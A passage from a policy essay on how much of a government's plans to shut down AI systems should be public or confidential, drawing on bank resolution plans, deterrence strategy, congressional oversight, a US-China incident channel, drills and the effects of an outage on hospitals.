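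This suggests that planning for a failure can change what people expect, which is what a deterrent plan has to do. But the estimate covers the whole requirement, so it doesn't separate the effect of the public sections from that of regulators reading the confidential ones. Governments also don't always follow the plan. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

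An AI developer could write a similar plan for its own shutdown. In the public section, it would say which services would stop first, how long customers might wait and what they could use in the meantime. The confidential section would cover the technical controls and the staff who operate them. California already lets companies redact their safety frameworks, but outsiders would learn more from a regulator's published verdict on the whole plan than from a redacted document.

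The comparison with banks is limited because a bank writes its plan for when it has already failed and its managers have little left to protect. A developer would be planning to switch off a product that was still making money, so regulators would have more reason to test whether the plan worked.

### A long secret plan and a short public one

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different division for a national strategy to deter attacks on American AI. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide officials from several departments. The government would publish a short statement based on this framework but deliberately less specific. The statement would warn that stealing a model's weights or sabotaging a data centre would have consequences, such as sanctions, but wouldn't match each offence with a fixed response.

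The proposal comes from a project that consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked such a strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. The ranking shows that they want a policy of this kind, but it doesn't show that this version would deter anyone.

Gekker and colleagues warn that by publicly declaring certain AI systems to be strategic assets, a government may signal to adversaries that the systems are both valuable and vulnerable, and so encourage the attacks it wants to prevent.

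The design carries over fairly well to plans for stopping a rival state's AI project. The rival needs to know what would provoke a response and how to avoid one, but the means of response can stay confidential, and some uncertainty about them may make the rival more careful. The public statement would also have to promise to leave compliant projects alone. Gekker and colleagues can mostly do without that promise, because a thief already knows that the way to avoid a response is to stop stealing.

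The design suits domestic shutdown plans badly because companies, unlike foreign spies, have a right to know the rules and appeal against them. If the detailed rules were classified, most of a developer's staff couldn't legally read them, and the developer would have to guess how to comply. Plans for domestic companies should reverse the proportions, with a long public rulebook and a short confidential annex of codes, contacts and technical details.

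If a government publishes a description of where it can shut down AI, a hostile state can learn what it might gain by taking over the controls. This is a reason to protect the controls well and keep their location out of the public text, but not to hide the law that allows officials to use them.

### Telling some people in private

Officials can share the confidential parts of a plan with AI developers without publishing them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose that officials regularly interview developers' employees and station inspectors inside companies whose systems affect national security, as nuclear regulators do at power stations. The interviews and inspections would mainly give the government information, but officials could also use them to explain those confidential parts.

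Briefing a company confidentially is unfair to its competitors, which would know less. Some staff would also need security checks to hear classified details. A small developer may have nobody with clearance, so the public text should include the parts it needs to comply.

Legislators can review plans that are kept from the public. American presidents must report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases to only eight senior members. Congress could likewise require the department to show a committee its confidential AI plans before using them, and the committee could announce whether the plans complied with the law. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for reports to Congress only after an order is issued. Committee oversight would partly answer EPIC's objection, but members who have read a classified plan can't ask independent engineers whether it makes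 sense.

Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who fear that their company's new model is dangerous but don't know who to contact in government. A hotline could help them only if officials advertised the number and promised to keep calls confidential. The people answering would also need training to tell an emergency from an ordinary software fault.

### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

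The agreement exists, but the channel may not be working yet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for the channel on 10 November without saying whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

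Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

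The definition of an incident would be the most useful thing to publish about the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises a harder case, in which one country's AI agents break into the other's infrastructure by accident. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this wasn't an attack.

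A shutdown could cause the same confusion. If the United States suddenly cut power to a data centre that Chinese companies used, Beijing might suspect sabotage aimed at China. US officials could call to explain what had happened without revealing the technical details. But the channel the governments have described is for reporting incidents, so they would have to agree separately to use it for warnings about planned interventions.

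### Practising together

Wasil and colleagues also want regular emergency drills, so that officials can find and correct faults in a plan. A drill for an AI shutdown should include the developer, its cloud provider and some customers, because each would find different faults. The developer might find that nobody on the night shift can authorise a shutdown, and a customer such as a hospital might find that its backup depends on the same model.

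Drills reveal parts of the plan to participants. Organisers can limit this by using a fictional company and a simplified version of the shutdown method. They can publish the date of the drill and how long the shutdown took, but describe any faults only after they are fixed. Security researchers commonly treat software flaws this way. The delay protects the system, and the promise to publish eventually gives officials a reason to fix it.

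States could also hold joint exercises, starting with something as simple as a test call, which would show each how quickly the other answers. But a rival might mistake a large national exercise held without warning for preparation for an attack.

### What hospitals and utilities need to know

Hospitals, power companies and other users who depend on a model may suffer most from a shutdown, although they have done nothing to cause it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. That was an accident, but an emergency order that arrived without warning could disrupt hospitals in much the same way.

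These users need to know which kinds of service might stop, how long an interruption could last, whether they can apply for an exemption, and who will tell them when service returns. They don't need to know the means or the targets.

Publishing the timetable for reviewing a shutdown order helps organisations that rely on the AI system prepare for an outage. Suppose a hospital reads 300 scans a day with an AI system and could read 200 without it. If a mistaken order under the AI Kill Switch Act took the system offline for a week, the time a first review could take, the hospital would build up a backlog of 700 scans. If it knew the timetable in advance, it could arrange for extra radiologists to read the additional 100 scans a day, but with a secret procedure it would have no basis for deciding how much help to arrange.

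If a power company uses a model to help balance supply and demand, its engineers must be able to take over safely, and they may lose that skill if they never practise. An hour's notice is almost useless unless the company has rehearsed the change.

Officials can't always give that hour's notice. If they warn a thousand hospitals that a model is about to stop, its developer and anyone misusing the model will hear about it too. Most preparation therefore has to rely on general notice, given months or years ahead, that such services may be interrupted. A government could require critical users to keep a backup that doesn't rely on the same developer, and check that it works.

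Such preparation would also make the threat of a shutdown more believable. Suppose that stopping a model would prevent 30 units of harm but cause 50 by disrupting hospitals and utilities. A sensible official wouldn't order the shutdown, and the developer knows that. If backups reduce the damage to 10 units, the order becomes worthwhile. Even a developer whose product is in every hospital can then no longer assume that the government won't switch it off.
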